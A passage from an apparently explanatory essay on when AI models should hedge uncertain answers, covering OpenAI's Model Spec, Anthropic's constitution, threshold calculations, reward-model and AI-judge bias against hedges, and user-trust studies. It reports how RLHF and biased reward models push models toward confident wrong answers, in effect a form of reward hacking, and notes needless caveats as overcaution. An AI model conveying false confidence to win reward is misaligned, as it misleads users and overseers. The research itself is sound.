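| Conversations users had flagged for errors, with web search | 22.5% | 775 | 3.2% |
| Conversations users had flagged for errors, without it | 9.6% | 904 | 17.0% |

OpenAI reported only relative figures, so a 26.8% fall could mean that the error rate went from 10% to 7.3% or from 40% to 29.3%. The flagged conversations may also overstate a new model's improvement, because users flagged them for mistakes that earlier models had made.

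Even so, gains of this size could make up for a lot of lost hedging. In the first row, the new model could stop hedging and still make fewer unhedged errors than the old one. The old model didn't hedge its error about Juan Soto, and if it rarely hedged its other errors, there was little hedging to lose.

But a developer can get the accuracy without giving up hedges. If a model still made 803 errors but hedged 200 of them, it would warn readers in 200 cases where an unhedged model wouldn't, yet the two could have the same hallucination rate. When OpenAI described its tests for the next Instant model, it said that a grading model with web access looks for factual errors. It didn't mention any allowance for errors the answer had flagged as doubtful, although its own Model Spec ranks a confident wrong answer below a hedged one.

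## The case for hedging only where it changes what the reader does

That ranking is in the Model Spec's "Express uncertainty" section, which comes close to a third view of hedging. On this view, a developer should care more about where a model hedges than how much, and a hedge that wouldn't change what the reader does is clutter.

Someone who holds this view can accept that ratings are a poor guide to how useful a warning is, because a rater comparing two answers about a dose won't take the drug. They can also accept that users are right to resent warnings they have no use for.

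### OpenAI's rule of thumb

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to communicate uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". This matters more the less sure the model is and the more a wrong answer could harm the user, where the harm could be a moment's embarrassment, the loss of a lot of money or a serious injury.

The words "or should" stop a model from reasoning that a user who never checks anything doesn't need to hear about its doubts. They also require someone to decide what ought to matter to the user, and during a conversation only the model can do that.

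A hedge is often the second choice. If a user asks for the population of Paraguay, OpenAI wants the model to search the web and give a dated estimate. It counts a flat figure from the 2022 census as a violation, because the figure is probably out of date. (GPT-5.2 Instant's answer about Juan Soto was a mistake of this kind.)

When the model hedges, it should use ordinary conversational language, such as "I don't know" if it has no leading guess and "I think" if it has one with a decent chance of being wrong. It should avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. If it is unsure of a quantity, it should round the number or give a range. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, OpenAI accepts "over 100" and "100-150" but not "127". In a long answer, the model can put the qualifier next to the doubtful part so it doesn't cast doubt on the rest.

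Two of the examples concern MD5 hashes. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a program calculates from a piece of text. A model is unlikely to work one out correctly without a tool, but it may have memorised a famous one. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so the model should give it without a hedge. If it adds "If I remember correctly", OpenAI counts that as a minor fault even though the hash is right. Yet OpenAI accepts a longer answer that recommends a dedicated tool and explains that the model recalls this hash because it appears so often online. That answer also implies some doubt, but it gives the user a reason to believe the hash and a way to check it.

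The model hasn't memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it isn't sure and recommend the tool. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe it's…" is a violation, and giving the same hash without "I believe" is a worse one. No hedge would make a guess useful here, because a guessed hash is almost certain to be wrong and a nearly correct one is useless.

Another example is the question of why one company, Acme, wants to acquire another, XYZ. OpenAI rejects both a flat "Acme wants to acquire XYZ because…" and a reply that it's hard to say and all just speculation. It accepts an answer that gives the reported reasons, adds others that Acme might have, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. That answer contains at least as many hedges as the vague one, but each applies to a particular claim, so an investor could see which parts rest on reporting and which are the model's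 own inference.

### A default that users can switch off

OpenAI gives each instruction in the Spec one of five levels of authority. "Express uncertainty" has the lowest, called guideline. Users and developers can override a guideline without saying so, through the context of the conversation. In OpenAI's example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides a guideline against swearing. The company puts as many rules as it can at this level, partly to avoid paternalism.

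This suits a user who asks for a best guess with no qualifications. But a user can also override the rule implicitly, arguably just by writing terse questions and thanking the model for terse answers. If that is enough to remove hedges, the model follows the user's taste for directness instead of the rule, and the third view becomes the second. The rule needs a limit that the guideline level doesn't supply, such as keeping a hedge about a dose unless the user has clearly asked the model to leave it out.

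### Revisions in 2026

OpenAI has revised the Spec three times since October 2025. In August 2026, according to its release notes, it removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. How a model handles a premise also affects the confidence its answer conveys. If a user asks why Mauritania moved its capital away from Nouakchott, a model that offers even a tentative reason implies that the capital moved, which it never did.

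A larger rewrite followed on October 29, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The rewrite organises the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of.

The same rewrite dropped most of the rules about style. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), OpenAI now deliberately leaves many details of style and personality open and expects users' preferences to settle them. Under OpenAI's description of honesty, saying "I think" is a matter of honesty rather than style, at least when the model is unsure. If it were a matter of style, users' tastes would now decide whether the model says it.

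Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, with guidelines still serving as weak defaults. The rule of thumb therefore probably still reflects what OpenAI wants, though its wording and the ranking of outcomes date from October 2025. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

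### Turning the ranking into thresholds

OpenAI ranks five possible outcomes from best to worst. The ranking has no numbers attached, so the values here are invented:

| Outcome | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 |
| Confident wrong answer | −1 |

Suppose the model has a probability p of being right. The average value of each option is then:

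- Plain answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- Hedged answer: 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.5
- No answer: 0

The plain answer beats the hedged one when 2p − 1 > 1.3p − 0.5, which means p is above 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. The hedged answer beats silence when p is above 0.5/1.3, or about 38%. So the model should answer plainly above 71%, hedge between 38% and 71%, and abstain below 38%. At 70%, the two answers are nearly tied, with "I think it's Nouakchott" worth 0.41 and "It's Nouakchott" worth 0.40.

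These thresholds depend heavily on the invented values. Suppose a hedged right answer is worth 0.95 and a hedged wrong one −0.1. The order is unchanged, but the model should now hedge whenever its confidence is between about 10% and about 95%. If the two values are 0.5 and −0.9 instead, it should never hedge, and should answer plainly above 50% and abstain below. A developer could therefore adopt OpenAI's ranking and end up with almost any amount of hedging. The right amount depends on how much a hedge takes away from a right answer compared with how much harm it prevents when the answer is wrong.

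Raters' votes record which answer won but not by how much. A rater who applied OpenAI's ranking to pairs of answers would behave like the scrupulous rater from earlier, picking the plain version 60 times in 100 when the model is 60% likely to be right. But under the original values, the hedged version is worth 0.28 on average and the plain one only 0.20, because a hedge gains 0.5 on each wrong answer and loses 0.2 on each right one. Even if the rater agreed with OpenAI about every outcome, a reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones would learn from those votes to favour plain wording between 50% and 71% confidence.

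OpenAI doesn't apply the ranking mechanically in its own examples. It counts two responses to a hard competition math problem as having minor issues. In one, the model admits that it failed and offers to keep trying, and in the other, it gives a wrong answer but points out an assumption it isn't sure of. The ranking puts giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one. But a user can work on a flawed solution when the doubtful step is marked, and can't do that with a wrong hash.

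### Higher stakes

Higher stakes make wrong answers worse, and one way to represent this is to multiply both negative values by the same number. A multiplier of 5 turns −0.5 and −1 into −2.5 and −5.

| Cost of wrong answers | Abstain below | Answer plainly above | What to do at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the original | 11% | 33% | Answer plainly |
| Half | 24% | 56% | Answer plainly |
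| Original | 38% | 71% | Hedge, just |
| Double | 56% | 83% | Hedge |
| Five times | 76% | 93% | Abstain |

At the same level of confidence, a model should answer plainly, hedge or decline depending on what happens if it's wrong. This fits one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't make out the label and ask for the name. OpenAI counts "It looks like ibuprofen" as a violation, even though "looks like" is a hedge.

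In the last row of the table, a hedge only halves the harm of a wrong answer. If hedges reliably got readers to check, a hedged wrong answer would do little harm beyond the trouble of checking, however high the stakes. If its value stays at −0.5 while the value of a confident wrong answer falls to −5, the model should hedge when it is between 38% and 96% confident. At 70% it would give the hedged answer instead of withholding it. So people who agree that a question is dangerous can still disagree about whether the model should hedge or abstain, because they have different expectations about how readers respond to hedges.

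Hedging here takes a fifth off the value of a right answer, so it also has to remove more than a fifth of the harm from a wrong one. Otherwise some other option is at least as good, whatever the stakes.

### When a hedge is worth the trouble

The rule of thumb is about behaviour, and the most obvious thing a hedge can make a reader do is check. That gives a simpler test. A reader who gets a plain answer and accepts it faces an expected loss equal to the chance of error times the cost of an error. A reader who gets a hedge and checks pays the cost of checking, whether or not the answer was right, but avoids the error. The hedge is worth giving when

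chance of error × cost of error > cost of checking

Here are four cases, with all costs converted into minutes of the reader's time and all numbers invented:

| What the reader wants | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Hedge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Mauritania, out of curiosity | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | No |
| Capital of Mauritania, to book a flight there | 30% | 300 | 90 | 1 | Yes |
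| Capital of France, to book a flight there | 0.01% | 300 | 0.03 | 1 | No |
| Maximum dose of a medicine | 2% | 10,000 | 200 | 10 | Yes |

The model should hedge the drug dose but not the trivia answer that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania, even though it is far surer of the dose. It can say without a hedge that Paris is the capital of France, even when money depends on the answer.

This test is a version of the threshold calculation, in which a hedge left the reader 0.2 worse off if the answer was right and 0.5 better off if it was wrong. If the 0.2 is the effort of checking, the reader spends it in both cases, so the loss from an error must be 0.7. Dividing 0.2 by 0.7 gives 29%, the chance of error above which a hedge was worthwhile.

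The result holds even if only some readers respond. If one in five checks after seeing a hedge, the total benefit of checking and the effort it takes both fall by four-fifths, so whichever was larger is still larger. If nobody responds, the hedge only adds reading time.

The test fails when the uncertainty can't be reduced. If doctors don't know which of two treatments works better, there is nothing to look up, so the formula gives the model no reason to hedge. The model should still hedge, because a patient who knows the question is open might choose the treatment that is easier to stop, and an investor who hears that a forecast is shaky might put in less money. OpenAI's wording covers these cases because it refers to the user's behaviour in general. To cover them, the formula needs "the cost of a sensible precaution" in place of "the cost of checking", and a smaller benefit if the precaution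 prevents only some of the harm.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's guidance on hedging starts from the model's confidence rather than the reader's behaviour. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model to be "calibrated", conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. It condemns "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or keep people happy. It also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious model.

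Both companies reject the worst kinds of hedging. The vague reply about Acme and XYZ would fail under either document, and so would a disclaimer that a model attaches to everything. The companies also agree that a model shouldn't state a shaky medical claim as fact.

OpenAI's rule of thumb and Anthropic's standard give different answers for the idle question about Mauritania. OpenAI's rule lets the model say "It's Nouakchott", since little depends on the answer. Under Anthropic's standard, a model that is 70% sure conveys more confidence than it has if it answers plainly, even when the stakes are low. "I think it's Nouakchott" would meet that standard and take only half a second longer. Anthropic's complaint about caveats doesn't obviously count against this wording, because the doubt is real and the wording is short.

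If a model hedges only when the stakes are high, a plain answer can mean either that the model is sure or that it decided its doubt didn't matter. The reader can't tell reliable answers from unreliable ones, just as with blanket hedging, and this is a practical reason to side with Anthropic here.

Hedging the dose creates the reverse problem. If the model says "I think" about a dose it is 98% sure of, in the same tone it uses for Nouakchott, which it is 70% sure of, the reader may conclude that the dose is a guess. The hedge would then reflect how bad an error would be as well as how likely it is, and calibration requires wording that reflects only the likelihood.

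A model can avoid this by separating the hedge from the advice. It could state plainly that the maximum is four tablets a day, then tell the reader to confirm this on the packet because an overdose is dangerous. The plain statement accurately conveys that the model has little doubt, and the stakes still justify the caveat. The model would decide whether to say "I think" based on its confidence, and whether to tell the reader to check based on the stakes. OpenAI's rule of thumb then works well for deciding when to add a caveat and how prominent to make a hedge, but less well for deciding when a plain statement is honest.

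### Guessing what is at stake

The third view is also hard for a model to apply, because the model usually lacks information about why someone is asking. A reader who is curious about Mauritania and one who is about to book a flight there may type the same words.

Suppose almost all of them are curious. With the numbers above, each curious reader who checks because of a hedge wastes 0.4 minutes on average, and each traveller who checks saves 89 minutes. The hedge is worthwhile overall if as few as one reader in 220 is a traveller. When the stakes vary this much, whether to hedge depends mostly on the few readers with a lot to lose, so a model with no information about its reader should hedge far more often than the typical reader needs. For anonymous questions, the third view therefore leads to nearly the same advice as the first.

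Hedging only where it changes what the reader does can also go wrong without anyone noticing. A user can ignore a needless "I think", but if the model wrongly decides that its doubt is irrelevant and leaves it out, the user doesn't know the doubt existed. In a passage of the October 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because that substitutes the model's judgment for the person's. OpenAI's solution is to have the model raise considerations that the user might have overlooked and leave the decision to them, which a short hedge does.

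Sometimes the model can't identify its reader. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 Spec that when another company builds its model into an application, the model can't tell whether there is a separate end user, or what that person does with its output. An answer may also reach someone other than the person who asked, as when a student copies "It's Nouakchott" into notes that someone else later uses to address a parcel. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the new Spec, models should consider the people who use or rely on their work as well as the person who requested it. This is sensible, but it means the model has to guess the stakes for more people.

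Memory of earlier conversations could help a model judge which hedges matter to a user. A model that knows a user is planning a trip to West Africa has good reason to hedge about Nouakchott. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on OpenAI's new rules for memory, describes how they limit this kind of inference. The model has to weigh the usefulness of a remembered detail against the risk that it is outdated or misread, and to distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. If the situation is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, if a payee's bank details have changed, an agent that pays bills automatically should stop and ask the user.

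Asking the user makes sense before a payment, but it's a clumsy way to decide whether a one-line answer needs a hedge. Few people who ask for a capital city want to be asked how much the answer matters to them. OpenAI already recognises in its 2025 Spec that trivial clarifying questions can waste a user's time. When someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to assume they mean Rochester, New York, answer, and mention that there are other Rochesters.

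The same approach works when the model doesn't know the reader's stakes. "It's probably Nouakchott, but check before you book anything" is useful to a traveller and takes a curious reader about two seconds to read. A percentage would be even more efficient, since readers can weigh "70%" against their own stakes, whereas "I think" could mean anything from 40% to 70% under the original thresholds. OpenAI's default against percentages therefore makes its rule of thumb harder to follow, because the model has to do more of the guessing about what is at stake for the reader.

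Supporters of the third view still have one good reason not to hedge every doubtful answer. If readers see "I think" on a dozen pieces of trivia, they may pay less attention when it appears next to a drug dose. In that case, each hedge takes half a second to read and also makes every later hedge less useful, so a model should save them for when they matter. The calculations above omit this second effect, and if it is large, a model should leave more of its minor doubts unstated than they suggest.

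## Do raters penalise hedges, and are they wrong to?

The more raters dislike hedges, the further a developer would have to depart from their ratings. Whether it should do so depends partly on whether raters are wrong to dislike them. A rater who marks down "I think it's Nouakchott" may be punishing honesty, or may have noticed that hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones. The evidence that reward models penalise hedges is strong, but it is more mixed for AI models that grade answers and thin for people.

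### The early evidence

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training to find the source of models' overconfidence. They found that the models used more weakeners than strengtheners before RLHF, and the reverse after it.

They then tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on public preference data. They gave it 183 question-and-response pairs, with questions such as "What is the capital of X?" and responses built from 30 common templates, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", therefore scored about three points lower than plain statements, and expressions of doubt scored nearly six points lower than plain statements.

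The preference data showed the same order, but the differences were much smaller. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and strengtheners in 2.95% and 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain ones. The researchers concluded that people are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

The difference in strength matters. If "9% less often" means that plain texts won about 54.5% of the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.18. The reward model's average gap was 5.89, which would mean that people pick the plain version more than 99% of the time. Some of this may be because the test used one-line answers, unlike most of the texts the reward model had learned from. But a reward model can clearly penalise hedges far more than its raters did. (The smaller gap isn't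 harmless either. With β at 0.1, it would cut the hedged share of answers from 50% to 14%.)

The preference data is also weak evidence that raters are prejudiced against hedges, because the comparisons didn't control for correctness. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so its preferences may not be human. Another consists of summaries, where a hedge can be inaccurate if the original text had none.

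### Current reward models

*One Bias After Another* tests the effect of the hedge alone. The researchers took questions on school maths, general knowledge and reasoning from four test sets, and wrote each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." They gave these to five reward models: the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, one from the research institute AllenAI, and three from the developer Skywork, including the top model on RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models.

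They judged the scores against an order that matches OpenAI's ranking of confident and hedged answers. A reward model can score a right answer lower for hedging and still follow this order. It breaks the order if it scores a hedged right answer below a wrong one, or scores a wrong answer higher when it is stated directly than when it is hedged.

All five reward models made both mistakes often. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost in picking the right answer over a wrong one when the right answer was the hedged one. It also shows how often a hedged wrong answer scored higher than the same answer without the hedge, as a simple average over the four test sets. The "after" columns show the effect of a correction.

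| Reward model | Accuracy lost, before | Accuracy lost, after | Hedged wrong answer wins, before | Hedged wrong answer wins, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 34% | 46% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 26% | 70% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 5% | 60% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 13% | 64% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 5% | 60% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. For the top-ranked model, Skywork Llama 8B, it fell from about 73% to 46%, which is worse than chance. The older OpenAssistant model seems the least biased, but it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose.

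The penalty varies with the subject. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, the AllenAI model correctly scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones 63% of the time. On the maths questions, it did so 6% of the time.

Penalising hedges would be easier to defend if reward models did it only when they could identify the right answer. To check this, the researchers separated the questions each model ranked correctly from those it got wrong. Skywork Llama 8B penalised hedges almost as often on the questions it got wrong. It scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version on 87% to 100% of them, depending on the test set, compared with 93% to 100% of the questions it ranked correctly.

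### Removing the penalty

The correction in *One Bias After Another* doesn't require any retraining. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and calculates the reward from that list. The researchers changed the state just before this last calculation:

1. They ran matched hedged and plain answers through the reward model and recorded its internal state at the last token, or piece of text.
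2. They averaged the states for the hedged answers, averaged those for the plain answers and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction, p, that separates hedged answers from plain ones.
3. For each new answer with state h, they removed the part of h that lies along p, leaving h − (p·h)p, and calculated the reward from that.

Suppose the state had only two numbers, one for hedging and one for quality, and the reward was quality minus twice the hedging. A good hedged answer with hedging 1 and quality 3 would score 1, and a worse plain answer with hedging 0 and quality 2 would score 2. If the hedging number were set to zero, the hedged answer would score 3 and the plain answer would still score 2.

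For most test sets, 500 examples were enough to find the direction. The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The correction also affected more than the one phrase used to find the direction. Where the original and corrected reward models disagreed about RewardBench 2 answers, GPT-5.1 rated the answers the corrected models favoured as expressing more uncertainty.

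The corrected scores also depended more on whether the reward model ranked the answers to a question correctly. The corrected AllenAI model scored the direct version of a right answer higher than the hedged version on 62% to 77% of the questions it ranked correctly, but on only 13% to 47% of those it ranked incorrectly.

This is a good result, but the correction removes a bias against hedges without giving the reward models much ability to judge them. Hedged wrong answers should always beat direct wrong ones, but after the correction they won between 46% and 70% of the time. The method can also discard useful information. The researchers tested it on answers that ended with a label of low, medium or high confidence, and measured the correlation between the label that scored highest and whether the reward model had the answer right. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B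 but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B, though a half-strength correction left the Llama model at 0.35.

The researchers also didn't train a language model on the corrected rewards, so they don't show that one would hedge in the right places. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, used a related method that treats hedging and confidence as separate traits, along with length, flattery and others, and identifies which of them affect the scores most in each new dataset. Separating hedging from confidence fits the OpenAssistant results, where the reward model penalised doubt without rewarding certainty. The method raised average accuracy on three tests of reward-model bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two small language models on corrected rewards and found less padding and flattery at about the same quality. They didn't report whether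 the models hedged differently.

### AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges to grade answers in place of people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five of these judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had added wording that expressed doubt or confidence to some of the answers without changing the facts.

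Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of one set of correct answers when they were plain and 48% when they were hedged, although it had the reference answer to compare them with. Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate fell only from 95% to 92%. In a separate test, the researchers added hedges to a stronger model's answers, and over 30% of the judges' preferences switched to a weaker model's answers.

Newer judges still penalise hedges, including large ones, even though the effect shrank with size among these older judges. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had seven models score answers to job interview questions. Hedged answers scored between 0.41 and 1.30 points lower than confident ones. The largest gap came from Llama 3.3 70B, which gave hedged answers 2.44 on average and confident ones 3.74.

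Part of that gap may be justified, because the paired answers don't always have the same content. In one example, the hedging candidate says they think problem-solving is one of their strengths and that they enjoy finding efficient solutions. The confident candidate says they break problems into smaller parts and apply efficient algorithms. An interviewer could reasonably prefer the second answer for its detail. Job candidates also have to persuade people, so a judge that marks down "I think" in an interview won't necessarily misjudge a reply about a capital city.

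Judges can be instructed to reward honest doubt. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a grading prompt that gives a confident, entirely wrong answer 1 out of 5, an unconfident, entirely wrong answer 2, and "I don't know" 3. An answer that expresses no uncertainty counts as confident. The prompt ranks these bad outcomes in the same order as OpenAI does, but it only works if the judge can tell which answers are wrong and doesn't treat the hedge itself as a sign of error, as Llama 3 8B seems to have done.

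### Human raters

People did better than the AI judges at the same task. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that human judges' verdicts depended on whether an answer was correct, not on its epistemic markers. But these people were judging correctness, whereas raters who supply preference data usually say which answer is better, often without a reference answer to check against.

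In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Raters scored the resulting summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and gave the cautious answers the lowest marks for quality. Across all the answers, how assertive an answer seemed correlated with how good it seemed at 0.68.

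The researchers point out that the causation could run in either direction, since good answers may sound more assertive. Besides adding hedges like "I think", the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal lowered an answer's rating more than any other fault they measured.

Their check on factual errors is more revealing. One group of raters marked errors, and the researchers marked a sample themselves for comparison. Excluding refusals, the raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The raters also missed more errors in assertive answers. So the raters misjudged the facts, and the direction of their mistakes varied with the tone of the answers. People in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026)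 made a similar mistake by rating correct answers as less likely to be correct when they were hedged.

Together, these studies suggest that people mostly ignore a hedge when they can easily see whether an answer is right, and take it as a sign that the answer is wrong when they can't. Preference data probably contains more answers that are hard to check. Hosking and colleagues also found that factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did.

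Training can make mistakes harder for raters to spot. In addition to their question-answering experiment, Wen and colleagues ran one in which people judged whether a model's code was correct. After RLHF, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points. Neither experiment involved hedges, but a developer that collects new ratings on such a model will get more votes for confident mistakes than in the first round, and will then train on those votes.

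### Evidence against a general penalty

A single hedging phrase cut Skywork Llama 8B's accuracy by 27 points, but in another study the model's rewards barely varied with hedging. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) tested it on 799 pairs of answers, one sound and one harmful, to requests for advice on medicine, money and other subjects. The correlation between the difference in reward and the difference in the number of hedge words was only 0.07, so answers with more hedges tended to get very slightly higher rewards.

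These results are compatible. The reward model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 pairs, by an average of 37 points, which was too large a gap for wording to matter much. The answers were about a paragraph long, with roughly three hedge words each, whereas *One Bias After Another* put the hedge at the front of a one-line answer. The advice in Puri and Prakash's examples also contains phrases such as "usually" and "tends to", which describe how often something happens more than how sure the writer is. So the penalty probably matters most for short factual answers that admit personal doubt, such as "I think it's Nouakchott", and much less for measured advice.

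The same study shows how easily the reward model's sensitivity to hedges can change. Puri and Prakash trained the model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, labelling the politer answer in each pair as the winner. Before training, the model had scored the politer answer higher in only 40% of the pairs. The winners happened to contain 37% more hedges, and after training the correlation between the model's scores and hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The researchers chose the winners themselves, so this isn't evidence that people like hedges.

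Reversing the penalty also risks rewarding hedges in bad advice. The retrained reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the advice pairs, up from none before retraining. The researchers suggest that this may be because the harmful answers in that test had more hedges on average.

Raters may not be the only source of overconfident wording. In their review, Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in four datasets of example conversations, which developers use before any preference training. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in three of them, though ambiguous markers were the largest group in most of the datasets. They also note that Leng and colleagues found a bias towards high stated confidence in a reward model and in a model trained on preferences.

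### How much of the penalty is deserved?

Hedged answers are less accurate on average. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. When Zhou and colleagues prompted models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty 53%.

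Suppose a rater cares only about correctness, can always recognise it, and flips a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. The rater compares a hedged answer with an unhedged one, and the answers have the error rates from *Wrong with Confidence*. If the errors are independent, only the unhedged answer is correct in 38% of comparisons, and only the hedged answer is correct in 14%. The rater flips a coin in the other 48%, and so picks the unhedged answer 62% of the time without caring about hedges.

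That is a larger lean than the roughly 54.5% in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined. The error rates come from different models and questions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But a difference in accuracy could easily account for the raters' whole penalty for hedging in that data, so it can't establish that they are prejudiced against hedges.

The penalty can do harm even when the rater chooses correctly. Suppose a rater is comparing answers about the capital of Mauritania and prefers "It's Nouakchott" to "I think it's Nouadhibou". The rater is right, because Nouadhibou is a different Mauritanian city. But the two replies differ in both the city and the hedge, and a reward model that has no information about the capital can only learn to penalise the hedge. The language model can then get a higher reward for "It's Nouadhibou", which is just as wrong and more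 misleading.

When a model stops hedging, readers lose a way to tell its better answers from its worse ones. The figures in *Wrong with Confidence* imply that the models hedged about 17% of their answers. If the models had given the same answers without hedging, the error rate among unhedged answers would have risen from 40% to about 44%.

That small increase also shows that these hedges gave little information about whether an answer was right. Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The study measured how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, which is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for perfect separation, and found a value of 0.56. A rater who treats a hedge as strong evidence of error is therefore overreacting, even though hedged answers are wrong more often.

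A rater choosing between two different answers can reasonably treat a hedge as weak evidence that the hedged answer is wrong. If the two versions word the same answer differently, both are right or both are wrong, so the hedge is no evidence about which is correct. Preferring the plain wording is then reasonable if the answer is right and a mistake if it's wrong. The reward models in *One Bias After Another* clearly make that mistake. The human studies show that people misread tone, but not how often they would choose the worse wording.

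### An experiment to separate wording from accuracy

Researchers could measure how much raters penalise the hedge itself by giving the same human raters two kinds of comparison. In natural pairs, raters would choose between a hedged answer and a plain one that models actually wrote to the same question. In matched pairs, the two options would be versions of one answer that differ only in "I think", which removes the effect of accuracy. As an invented example, if plain answers won 65% of natural pairs and 55% of matched ones, wording would explain roughly 5 of the 15 points above an even split, and differences between the answers would explain the other 10.

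Each matched pair has a hedged and a plain version of the same answer. That answer should be wrong in half of the pairs, and half of the raters should see the correct answer before they choose. Raters who know that both versions are wrong have good reason to choose the hedged one, so if they still choose the plain one, they are penalising honesty.

When raters can't see the correct answer, the researchers could instead tell them how often the model is right on similar questions, and vary that figure. Raters should mostly choose the plain version when told 95% and the hedged one when told 40%. If they choose the plain version equally often in both cases, they are responding to tone.

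The experiment needn't be expensive. Detecting a preference as small as 54.5% would take roughly 1,000 independent comparisons per condition, and Hosking and colleagues collected 7,200 annotations for their study of assertiveness.

A developer could also use the results to decide what to change. If the penalty appeared only in natural pairs, the developer could add matched pairs to the preference data, so that the reward model has to learn about accuracy and wording separately. If the penalty appeared in matched pairs but vanished when raters saw the correct answer, the developer could give raters the answer and more time to check it. If it persisted when raters saw the answer, better-informed raters wouldn't help, and the developer would have to change the raters' instructions or correct the reward model directly.

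## What hedged answers do to users' trust and decisions

Because users act on answers, a hedge that makes raters prefer another answer may still be worth including if it helps users make better decisions. Researchers who study this measure four things that are easy to confuse. Liking is how satisfied someone is with an answer or a system. Trust is how far they believe it. Reliance is what they do with it, such as accepting it without checking. Accuracy is how often they end up with the right answer, and it matters most here because a hedge can lower the other three without improving accuracy.

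Suppose people accept 80% of a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, and hedging lowers both rates to 60%. Over-reliance falls because they accept fewer wrong answers, but they also reject twice as many right ones and are no better at telling the two apart.

### First-person hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. Some saw plain answers from the engine, some saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", and some saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but…". First-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. They also made people's own answers more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.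 The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant. (*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises this study as finding no gain in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues reported one.)

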